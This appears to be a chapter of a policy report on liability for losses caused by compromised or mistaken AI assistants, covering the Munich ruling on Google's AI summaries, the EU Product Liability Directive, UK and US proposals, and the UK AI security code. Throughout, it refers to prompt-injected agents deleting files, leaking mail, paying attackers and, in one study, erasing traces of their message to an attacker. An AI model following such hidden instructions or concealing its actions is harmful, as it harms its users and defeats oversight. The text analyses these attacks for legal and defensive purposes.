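The argument for holding users responsible starts with the fact that they decide what an assistant may do with their email, files and money, even though they can't inspect the provider's servers. A hijacked agent that can read a whole mailbox and pay bills without asking can do far more damage than one that can only draft letters. The provider can't set these permissions well for users because it doesn't know whether a mailbox holds recipes or merger documents.

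Users also know what a task is for. In HAT-Lab, only the participants knew that heart surgery did not belong in a flight booking. A bookkeeper knows which suppliers the firm pays and roughly what it owes them. Users who can't tell whether an agent is compromised can still reduce the possible damage in advance, for example by giving it a payment card with a low limit.

Compensation also creates what economists call moral hazard. If the provider refunded every wrong payment, users would have less reason to read a confirmation box before clicking on it. The provider would recover the refunds by raising prices, so careful customers would pay for careless ones. Many people already prefer to let agents work unsupervised, as most of the experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey did. It seems fair for people who enjoy this convenience to bear some of its risk.

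This argument works best for losses that depend on the user's own choices. Most employees exposed to EchoLeak hadn't chosen to connect Copilot to their mailboxes, since their employers had bought it for that purpose. Users can also choose only among the settings the provider offers. Moral hazard applies to providers too, because a company that never pays for harm has less reason to prevent it. A court can also reduce the payment to a careless victim instead of denying it entirely.

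### Google's defence that users can check

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI-written summary that began with "Yes". The summary described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and listed the signs of the supposed scam and what readers could do about it. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source linked in the summary was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

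The publisher and a company it owned complained by email through a lawyer on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar text.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The order was an interim injunction, so it awarded no damages and didn't depend on whether Google had been careless.

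Google relied on earlier decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that a search engine has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation, because it can't be expected to check every website it links to. The Munich judges decided that this didn't fit AI summaries, which they treated as Google's own statements. The summary had made claims that none of the linked sources made. Google could have checked it against those sources, and people can find their way around the internet without such summaries. The judges also pointed out that the publisher couldn't have sued the linked websites, since they hadn't made the claims.

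Google's other defence was that readers could check the summary themselves using its links. Its lawyers argued at the hearing that users know "that information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted", as translated in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The judges accepted that readers might be able to check, but said that being able to disprove a statement with more research doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers whose front page makes a complete claim, even if some readers go on to read the article inside. The summary made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The judges added that if everybody had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google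 claimed for it.

Checking the linked sources might not have helped readers much in general. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi in which 91% of Google's summaries were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. If every wrong summary also lacks support, finding no support in the links raises the chance that a summary is wrong only from 9% to 15%.

The ruling was about false statements by Google's AI, which had not been compromised. The companies that sued were the subjects of a summary rather than users who had relied on one, so the judges didn't have to decide who should compensate a reader who acts on a false answer.

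Google said in June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. It then announced an appeal but settled before a higher court could rule. According to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, neither side would say whether the settlement included a payment or why they ended the case.

### How far the ruling reaches

Other German courts have disagreed about how to treat Google's AI answers. In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in the case of a doctor. On 28 August a colleague had told him that searching for his name with the German word for a suspension from work brought up an account saying he had been convicted of a crime (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The events were real but concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. The court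 then issued an emergency order without hearing Google first, so Google can still challenge it.

In June, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, heard a perfume company's complaint about summaries that mentioned its brands next to links to cheaper imitations. The court treated the summaries as a new kind of search result and found no infringement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. The Berlin summaries accurately repeated what other websites said, whereas the Munich and Aachen answers contained made-up connections. The decisions may be easier to reconcile than they look, but no higher court has settled the question.

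These differences matter for compromised systems. If an intruder rewrote the system prompt behind Google's summaries, the Munich judges' point that only Google controls its AI would seem to apply, although Google could reply that it had lost control. If someone planted a false claim on a web page and the summary repeated it, comparing the summary with its sources would reveal no error, and the case would look more like the Berlin one.

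According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), a Hamburg court found in September 2025 that Google must react once someone shows specifically that a statement is false, but didn't hold it liable for every mistake. LG München I also considered whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint, but didn't need to decide because the publisher had complained twice.

A duty that begins with a complaint suits defamation, because people recognise false claims about themselves. It protects users of compromised systems much less, because they can't complain until they notice a problem. Most of HAT-Lab's participants didn't notice one, even with a warning on the screen.

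### Contracts that make the customer responsible

The Munich publisher had no contract with Google about the summaries, so no contract terms could remove its claim. Business customers of AI companies do have contracts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its Commercial Terms, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" if the company's AI makes a mistake.

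As the law firm describes it, the clause applies to organisations that buy the service for their work, and it covers mistakes. Customers could argue that an intruder's change to the provider's servers isn't a mistake by the AI. The provider could answer that a wrong payment is a mistake whatever caused it. The outcome would depend on the rest of the contract and the law that governs it.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. A provider can't know whether a customer uses its model to write menus or to calculate drug doses, and it could hardly promise to cover every resulting loss. The customer knows what is at stake and can add checks or buy insurance. If a company lets an agent that reads strangers' emails also pay invoices, it may well be the least-cost avoider.

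The case for making customers responsible is much weaker if the provider caused the problem. If the hostile instruction in Amazon's coding assistant had worked, a rule that made customers solely responsible would have left them with a loss they couldn't have prevented. It would also have given Amazon less reason to fix the credential that let the attacker in. A large customer might negotiate a better clause, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms.

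Private users have even less bargaining power, and many don't know what they have agreed to. The law gives them some protection. In the European Union, for instance, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, so that companies cannot blame the software. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace staff with AI just to avoid liability for errors. He cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline lost the case after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

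In that case, Schneier's principle protected the user. But if a private person runs a shopping agent, that person deploys it, and the same principle would make them responsible to the shop. Dickinson Wright says that the usual account of American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, and that almost every state has a statute under which a contract made by an electronic agent can bind someone who never reviewed it. A user whose agent orders something after reading a hostile web page might therefore have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the provider. Schneier raises the same problem about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases, asking why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't take responsibility for a purchase the customer doesn't want.

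A proposed US bill could move some of the risk back to companies that build or run AI agents. Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, announced it in October 2026. It could make those companies civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack other systems, but it deals more with harm to outsiders than with how a provider and its customers divide losses.

### What users think, and what their precautions achieve

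In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. They asked who should protect the data shared in these conversations. Eleven gave the main responsibility to the companies that make the chatbots, six to users and four to the government.

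Participants who saw protection as their own job took more precautions. One of them said, "The only person that will care about you is you." Those who expected the company to protect them shared sensitive details more freely, which supports the moral hazard argument to some extent. But ten of the 21 participants took precautions and only six put the main responsibility on users, so at least four protected themselves although they thought the job belonged mainly to someone else.

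The cause may also run in the other direction, because people who know how to protect themselves may find it easier to accept responsibility for doing so. Some participants who took no precautions said that they didn't know how and that the manufacturer should therefore do it. The interviews covered 21 people and included no records of what they did, so they can't show that making users responsible would make them more careful.

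The precautions were mostly about privacy, so they help with some compromises and not others:

- Several people left out names and dates, and one asked the chatbot to discuss her problems as if they belonged to a woman in a book. This reduces what a thief can learn from a stolen conversation. It can't hide what the account already contains, and the Reprompt attack on Copilot obtained the user's name and location.
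- One person stopped ChatGPT from using her messages for training. This may keep her words out of future models, but it doesn't protect her from an attacker who takes over the current one.
- Another used an ad blocker and a VPN, which hides the user's internet address. Neither affects what a compromised chatbot does with the text it receives.
- One muted her laptop's camera and microphone, which guards against spying through the laptop and has nothing to do with the chatbot's answers.

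None of these measures would have protected anyone from bad advice. If someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt to discourage people from seeking help, a user who hid behind a fictional character would have received the same harmful answer as everybody else. Kwesi and colleagues also found that people felt far more comfortable sharing their emotions once they had taken precautions, which could leave more for an intruder to find.

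Thirteen of the 21 participants never read privacy policies, and seven wrongly believed that American health privacy law protected their conversations. One participant thought the chatbot should offer more privacy by itself, because "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN." A provider that relies on its users' precautions therefore needs people to take them even in a crisis.

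### What common safety advice can prevent

Advice for users of AI assistants tends to include the four measures in the table, each of which works against some kinds of compromise.

| Advice | What it reduces | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the assistant's access to what the task needs | Theft and damage by a hijacked agent, whether the cause is a hostile email, a bad tool or a backdoor | Bad advice, and misuse of the access that the task does need |
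| Require approval for payments | Payments that the user never wanted | Data theft, and payments that look right, such as an inflated fare |
| Check stored memories and saved instructions | Memory poisoning and changes to settings such as ChatGPT's Custom Instructions | Anything that leaves no entry, such as EchoLeak or an altered model |
| Verify important answers with an independent source | Bad advice, whatever the cause | Theft and other actions that don't appear in the answer |

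Limiting an agent's access protects users even if they notice nothing wrong, because an agent that can't open the mailbox can't send its contents to anyone. But each restriction also makes the agent less useful. A user can give an agent access to one folder instead of the whole drive, but an email assistant needs to read email to do its job.

How well payment approval protects users depends on how the provider builds it. If the agent writes the text of the approval request, a hijacked agent can present a payment to the attacker as the electricity bill. The request should take the recipient and amount directly from the payment system, and the user should know what to expect. It also has to appear rarely, since people become less attentive to repeated warnings.

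Finding nothing odd in an assistant's stored memories rules out only one kind of compromise, so the assistant could still be compromised in another way.

Verification works against the widest range of bad answers because it can catch a mistake whether an attacker or a hallucination caused it. The source has to be independent, like the official documentation that helped some of the developers in Oh and colleagues' study. But even perfect verification of an answer won't show users whether the assistant has copied their files to a stranger.

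### When ignoring the advice makes sense

The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that people who ignore security advice can be behaving rationally. Following the advice takes everybody's time, while only a few people would have suffered the harm it prevents. Advisers tend to count the harm but not the users' time.

Suppose an AI assistant has 1.2 billion users and its provider asks each of them to spend one minute a week checking the assistant's settings and memories. That would take 20 million hours a week, at a cost of £400 million if an hour is valued at £20.

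The weekly check takes each user 52 minutes a year, worth about £17 at £20 an hour. If one user in 1,000 lost £500 a year to a compromised assistant (these figures are invented), the average loss would be 50p per user. Even if the check prevented every loss, it would be worth only about 90 seconds of each user's time per year. If an hour of someone's evening is valued at £5 instead, the check still costs more than £4 a year to save at most 50p.

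This reasoning has limits. An average loss of 50p can include someone losing their savings, and people may reasonably pay more than the average to avoid such a disaster. A check can also protect others, as when Callum McMahon reported the poisoned LiteLLM package and PyPI withdrew it for everyone. But most weekly checks of a memory list would find nothing.

Herley's argument counts against routine effort by everybody, but rare checks may still be worthwhile when a lot is at stake. Before an agent pays £10,000 to a new bank account, the user can ring the supplier on a number they already had. The call takes three minutes of the user's time, worth £1. If it always exposes a wrong account, it is worth making when more than one such payment in 10,000 would otherwise go astray. For a £30 order, it would be worth making only if more than one order in 30 would go wrong. The user can decide whether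 to call from the amount at stake, without judging whether the agent is compromised.

The same applies to an assistant's advice about a medicine dose or a contract, because a mistake is hard to undo and a pharmacist or lawyer can check the answer without using the assistant. Users can skip this check for requests like a dinner recipe.

Providers can make these rare checks much less work for users. A payment service can detect when a recipient is new and an amount unusual, and ask for confirmation only then. Restricting access can also be a one-off decision. If each of the 1.2 billion users spent ten minutes on it once, the total would be 200 million hours, as much as ten weeks of the weekly check. A provider would save users most of that time by shipping the assistant with narrow access and letting them widen it when a task required more.

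## Responsibility on organisations: the EU Product Liability Directive

The contract clause making business customers "solely responsible" for an AI's mistakes would not work against a private person in the European Union harmed by a defective AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for certain kinds of damage, and companies can't limit that right by contract. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive replaces one from 1985 and names software in its definition of a product.

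The new rules apply to products that companies first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December". Because the old directive continued only for products from before that date, neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the wording.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. The law firm Jones Day reported that by June only Hungary had done so, and ten others, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, had published draft laws. Some of the remaining 16 may have acted since. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive against a company, because directives bind states rather than companies.

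### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems as examples of software in recital 13 of the adopted text. Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU directive, which explain its rules and help courts interpret them. The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, including free services that a company supplies as part of its business.

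The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product can count as one too, so a bank could be liable for a chatbot it offers under its own brand. A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control, which might include heavy fine-tuning, and then supplies it. An employer that only buys Copilot for its staff isn't a manufacturer.

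If a poisoned model makes a product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from the maker of the product or the maker of the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

Assistants that were already on the market stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Giving an old chatbot access to users' files might qualify, but a routine update probably wouldn't.

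### Whether a hijacked system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, the product's ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove a defect, because even a reasonably secure product can be compromised.

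Under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice beside every reply, like the one in HAT-Lab, wouldn't excuse the provider. Google's similar argument, that readers could check its summaries, failed in Munich. The recital also counts some lapses of concentration as foreseeable use. This matters because Li and colleagues thought the main reason people missed the attacks was that they were absorbed in their work.

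A product isn't defective just because a better one exists. In the hijacking competition, attacks worked far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Claude Opus 4.5. That gap alone wouldn't make an agent running on Gemini defective, but a victim could use it as evidence of how safe developers can make their products.

Prompt injection is harder to judge because nobody knows how to prevent it entirely, so a provider could argue that the public can't expect complete protection. A victim could answer that an agent shouldn't be able to delete a family's photographs on a stranger's instruction without asking first. The victim's argument fits the Directive better, because courts have to consider a product's whole design, and a provider that can't stop every hijacking can still limit what a hijacked agent can do.

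It is less certain that the Directive covers bad advice, because information doesn't count as a product. If a compromised chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, the victim would argue that the software had failed, and the provider might compare the answer to a mistake in an e-book. Recital 32 helps the victim, because it holds manufacturers liable for harmful behaviour if they designed a product that could develop unexpected behaviour.

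### Proof for a victim who saw nothing

Victims don't have to prove that anyone tampered with the system. An agent that deletes someone's photographs because of a faulty update can be just as defective as one that deletes them on an intruder's orders. Users who can't tell a compromise from an ordinary error may therefore have a claim. But they have to show that the agent caused the loss, which may be difficult if several programs had access to the files.

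A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs, once the victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court can also make the company compile records into a new document or present them in a form that is easy to understand. It must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

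- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions AI, victims can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

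Jones Day expects countries to apply the Directive differently because it doesn't define "plausibility" or "excessive difficulties". Sweden's draft would require a victim to seek disclosure before relying on the presumption for complex cases. Finland's would not, although seeking disclosure may strengthen the claim.

Someone whose photographs have vanished can show an empty folder and the permissions they gave the agent. The user in HAT-Lab's email task would have had much less evidence, because the agent had deleted the traces of its message to the attacker. A company also can't disclose records that it doesn't keep. Apple, for example, would have little to hand over from its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a court could hardly treat that as a refusal to disclose them.

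### Updates, attackers and careless users

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they had put the product on the market. That defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so the provider of an online assistant remains responsible while it runs the service. If an intruder rewrote the system prompt two years after launch, the provider would still have had control in this sense, even though it never authorised the change.

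The Directive makes companies pay for damage caused by missing security updates but does not require them to supply updates. The requirement to supply them comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, as the passage of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31* shows.

A company also isn't liable if it proves it didn't put the product on the market. This defence could help LiteLLM's maintainers, because the attacker published the poisoned packages without their approval. The defence wouldn't have helped AWS, whose own release process sent customers the planted instruction in Amazon Q.

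When a defect and an attack together cause damage, the provider owes the victim the same compensation as if there had been no attacker. Recital 55 of the Directive gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. A victim who never finds the attacker can still collect from the provider.

The victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate compensation. The recital's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update. Users of online assistants rarely have to install anything, so disputes are more likely to involve a user who approved a payment or a deletion without reading the request. A court could find the agent defective because its designers should have expected inattention, and still reduce compensation because this user was unusually careless.

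### Deleted photographs and leaked messages

Suppose a woman in an EU country uses an agent launched in 2027 to tidy the files on her home computer. The agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and deletes 20 years of family photographs. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, so she can claim compensation if she shows that the agent was defective. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce her compensation.

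If a specialist charges €1,200 to recover some of the photographs, she can claim that cost. She may also get compensation for losing the rest if her country's law allows it. If a court found her 25% responsible because she had ignored a security update, it might award her €900 of the €1,200.

A user whose files are deleted usually has no material loss to claim if she can restore them all from a backup at no cost. This gives the provider a reason to make deleted files recoverable, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) advises software companies to use backups to control their liability. A wedding photographer couldn't claim for personal pictures that she also used to advertise, because the Directive excludes data with any professional use.

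A compromised assistant might silently send a man's private messages to a stranger. The messages would still be in his account, not destroyed or corrupted, and the recitals distinguish such leaks from lost data. A privacy violation doesn't by itself create a claim under the Directive, but he could claim for personal injury if the leak caused him a medically recognised psychological illness.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is more useful to him. It lets people claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by an organisation's violation of the Regulation. The organisation is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in doesn't by itself prove poor security, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate.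 The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk, so the man might learn of the leak without noticing anything.

| What happened | Does the Product Liability Directive cover the loss, if the system was defective? |
|---|---|
| An agent deleted private photographs | Yes |
| An agent deleted files that their owner also used for work | No |
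| An agent damaged a laptop that its owner used both at home and for work | Yes |
| An assistant leaked private messages | Not by itself, but the GDPR may apply |
| A compromised chatbot's advice led to an injury | The injury is covered, but the advice may count as information |
| An agent paid an attacker's invoice | No, because the loss is purely financial |

### How the time limits run

Victims have three years to go to court, starting when they know, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. The period therefore doesn't start while a victim has no reason to suspect a compromise. But the right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, whatever the victim knew, or after 25 years for personal injuries that take a long time to appear.

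Suppose an assistant launched on 1 March 2027 corrupts a user's private archive in 2028. The user finds the damage in 2030 and reasonably blames an old hard disk. If the provider reveals in June 2033 that someone had hijacked that version of the assistant, the user has until June 2036 to sue. If the provider reveals this only in June 2036, the user has about nine months, because the ten-year limit, which runs from the launch, ends on 1 March 2037.

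A public notice could start the three-year period for people who should have seen it. If the provider says nothing, victims can have more time under the three-year rule, but the ten-year period keeps running. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but ordinary updates don't.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Companies can't claim under the Directive. A law firm whose confidential documents leaked through a flaw like EchoLeak would have to rely on other national law or its contract, which might make the firm solely responsible. Of HAT-Lab's nine faults, only two seem able to cause damage the Directive covers. The false depression report could lead to harmful treatment, and the malicious software package could wipe a hobby programmer's files. The inflated fare and the email attack don't seem to qualify, because the first causes a financial loss and the second a leak.

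Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the developers charge for the software, or if they collect personal data in return and use it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility with other programs. Putting the software in an open repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the original developers aren't.

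### Britain's proposals and the law the EU withdrew

The Directive does not apply in Great Britain. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that British strict liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so most chatbots fall outside it. The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposes to treat software and AI systems as products in its *Product liability* consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would still have to pass a law.

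The proposals resemble the EU rules in many ways. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) notes that they cover corrupted data but not leaks. One difference, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), is that the Commission would leave connected digital services out of the definition of a product, because it thinks victims can sue the producer directly.

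The Commission also has a different approach for cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The company could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. On a £1,000 claim, a company that would have to spend £5,000 on expert evidence would save money by paying £500, even if it was sure to win. Victims with small claims could therefore expect to recover about half their losses without a long dispute. But providers might accept so many alleged defects that nobody could tell from the payments which products were unsafe.

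Northern Ireland has to implement the EU Directive. Someone in Belfast could therefore have a claim against a chatbot's provider when someone in Liverpool with the same loss does not.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to the Product Liability Directive, for victims who claim that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the fault and what the system did. Companies could also have brought claims under it, and it could have covered financial losses where national law did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

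### The American bill and hijacked agents

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It concerns agents that hack other people's computers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that it would apply the main federal hacking law to two groups:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
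- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent was capable of it.

Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI agent was doing.

The bill seems to cover some agents that outsiders have hijacked, although MeriTalk's account doesn't mention them. A developer's liability would depend on the agent's abilities and the precautions against hacking. If an outsider used a poorly protected agent to break into a hospital's computers, the developer could be liable to the hospital. It would be harder to hold the operator responsible, because the operator didn't choose the attack and a court would have to find that the operator was reckless.

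The bill offers much less to the agent's own user. Someone whose assistant leaked their messages had given it access to those messages, so it is doubtful that the assistant hacked anything. Users could even become defendants, since Hawley says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that his plan would also make them liable if they deploy agents recklessly.

Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability standards as other manufacturers, but a rule about recklessness and reasonable precautions still depends on fault. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, is closer to the EU's approach because it would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation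 Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Neither bill is law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. American victims may not have to wait for Congress, because in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead.

### The argument over strict liability

Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) quotes two reasons for strict liability from the British consultation. Manufacturers are better able than individual victims to spread losses through insurance or prices, and victims struggle to prove what went wrong. The second reason applies especially to compromised AI systems, whose records belong to the provider.

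Strict liability can also encourage prevention. In the earlier invented example, a provider that had to compensate every victim would pay £50,000 without the fix and £20,000 with it, including the £10,000 cost of the fix. As the least-cost avoider, the provider would therefore buy the fix, and no court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care for an AI system.

Critics worry that a single large claim could bankrupt a small developer, such as a company with two employees. The Directive gives small developers limited help by allowing a larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product to agree by contract not to recover the cost of a defect from them. The small company remains liable to the victim, and the agreement does not help when the company sells directly to consumers. Exempting small companies altogether would leave their customers unprotected and could encourage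 large companies to sell risky products through small ones.

Insurance could turn the risk of a ruinous claim into a regular cost, but insurers would struggle to price it when nobody knows how often AI systems are compromised. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at an event for the US Congress discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents.

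The Directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product. This addresses another objection, that liability seems to punish companies for attacks that no care could prevent. The defence would be strong for a backdoor like the ones Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, if anyone could build one into a commercial chatbot. It would be weak for prompt injection, which security experts have known about for years.

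Countries may remove this defence. Finland's draft does so, while Sweden and Germany plan to keep it, partly to make insurance costs predictable, according to Jones Day.

Even when a company can't prevent an attack, it can often limit the damage, for example by keeping deleted files for a month. Compensation also spreads the loss. If one user in 1,000 loses £500 a year, as in the earlier example, covering every loss would cost 50p per user a year, plus the cost of handling claims. Careful users would pay for careless ones, but checking the assistant's settings every week would take each of them time worth far more than that.

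Open models are the hardest case. Opponents of strict liability fear that developers will stop publishing models if they may have to pay for what strangers do with them. The exemption protects volunteers, but it is less clear how it applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services. The recitals also describe free software as software that anyone may use, modify and share, while some open models have licences that restrict their use. Keith reports that liability is also harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model.

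Supporters can reply that the Directive puts the risk on companies that build open models into products. Such a company can scan the model's files for backdoors, which its customers can't do. It might instead buy a closed model from a large supplier that can share the cost of a claim, which would reduce the use of open models even though their developers are exempt. The Directive is too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

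The calculation in favour of strict liability assumed that every victim would claim. If only one in ten did, the provider in the example would pay £5,000 without the fix and £11,000 with it, so leaving the flaw in place would be cheaper. The fix saves money only if more than a quarter of victims claim successfully, which is unlikely if they notice as little as HAT-Lab's participants did. Telling every affected user would raise the number of claims, so a provider has a financial reason not to tell them unless the law requires it.

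## Responsibility on governments: the UK code of practice and the EU duty to report

A government can force a provider to disclose a compromise, which neither users nor competitors can do. It can also set minimum duties for every company on the market, so that a company that pays for good security doesn't lose customers to a cheaper one that skips it.

Private organisations can also test AI systems and publish warnings. Varonis found flaws in Copilot by itself, and PyPI could block the poisoned LiteLLM package for everyone. But a security company can usually examine only what a provider lets its customers reach. A public authority with the legal power to demand a model's files could run the backdoor scans that customers of a hosted chatbot can't, and could warn the public even if the provider objected. Britain has so far asked companies to follow a voluntary code, while the EU now requires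 some of them to report attacks.

### The duties in the UK code

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and apply mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators put it to use. These two groups roughly match providers and deployers, respectively. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One company can belong to all three groups.

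| Group | Some of its main requirements |
|---|---|
| Developers | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts; record where public training data came from; publish hashes of model components that others use; test the security of a system before release |
| System operators | Give the system only the permissions it needs; log what the system and its users do; have a plan for incidents |
| Data custodians | Check and clean the data; make sure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data |

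These requirements address many of the attacks described so far. For example, if someone reports a poisoned web page, a developer that has recorded where its training data came from can check whether the page was included. DSIT admits that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code requires system operators to log the system's actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of a breach. The Amazon Q attack showed that logs help little if nobody reads them in time. The code also recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts, which they "may" show to users. If xAI had published a complete log of this kind, users could have seen when someone changed Grok's prompt.

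### What operators have to tell users

Under the code, system operators have to tell users:

- where and how the system uses and stores their data, and who can see it
- the system's limitations and the ways it might fail
- security threats that the developer can't resolve
- their reasons for using a poorly documented or poorly secured component
- any plan to update the model, before the update
- any update that is relevant to security, with a clear explanation.

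The third item covers prompt injection. The notice should describe the risk and recommend what to do about it, though the employees exposed to EchoLeak could have done nothing useful in response. Advance notice of model updates may help more, because a user who knows that no update is due has slightly more reason to report a sudden change in the system's answers.

The code does not outright require anyone to tell users that an attacker has compromised the system. It only recommends that developers and operators support users during and after an incident, in a way that their contracts set out. An operator that quietly removed a hostile sentence from a system prompt could argue that it had restored the old version and had no update to announce. AWS would have had a weaker case, because it replaced the bad version of its coding assistant with a new release.

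### What voluntary status means, and who follows the code

A company that claims to follow the code has to meet every provision worded with "shall", but no company has to make that claim, and no regulator fines companies that ignore the code. The code can still have some force through contracts. Operators that follow it should make sure their outside suppliers do too, so a large customer such as a bank could make following the code a condition of buying.

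The code also became the basis of a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the standards body ETSI adopted in December of that year with almost the same provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. A companion document explains how to assess whether an organisation meets the standard, so customers can ask for an assessment instead of relying on a promise.

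The standard is also voluntary. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists it as valid from 31 December 2025 and names no directive or regulation that it belongs to (*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). Meeting it therefore doesn't by itself show that a company has complied with any EU law.

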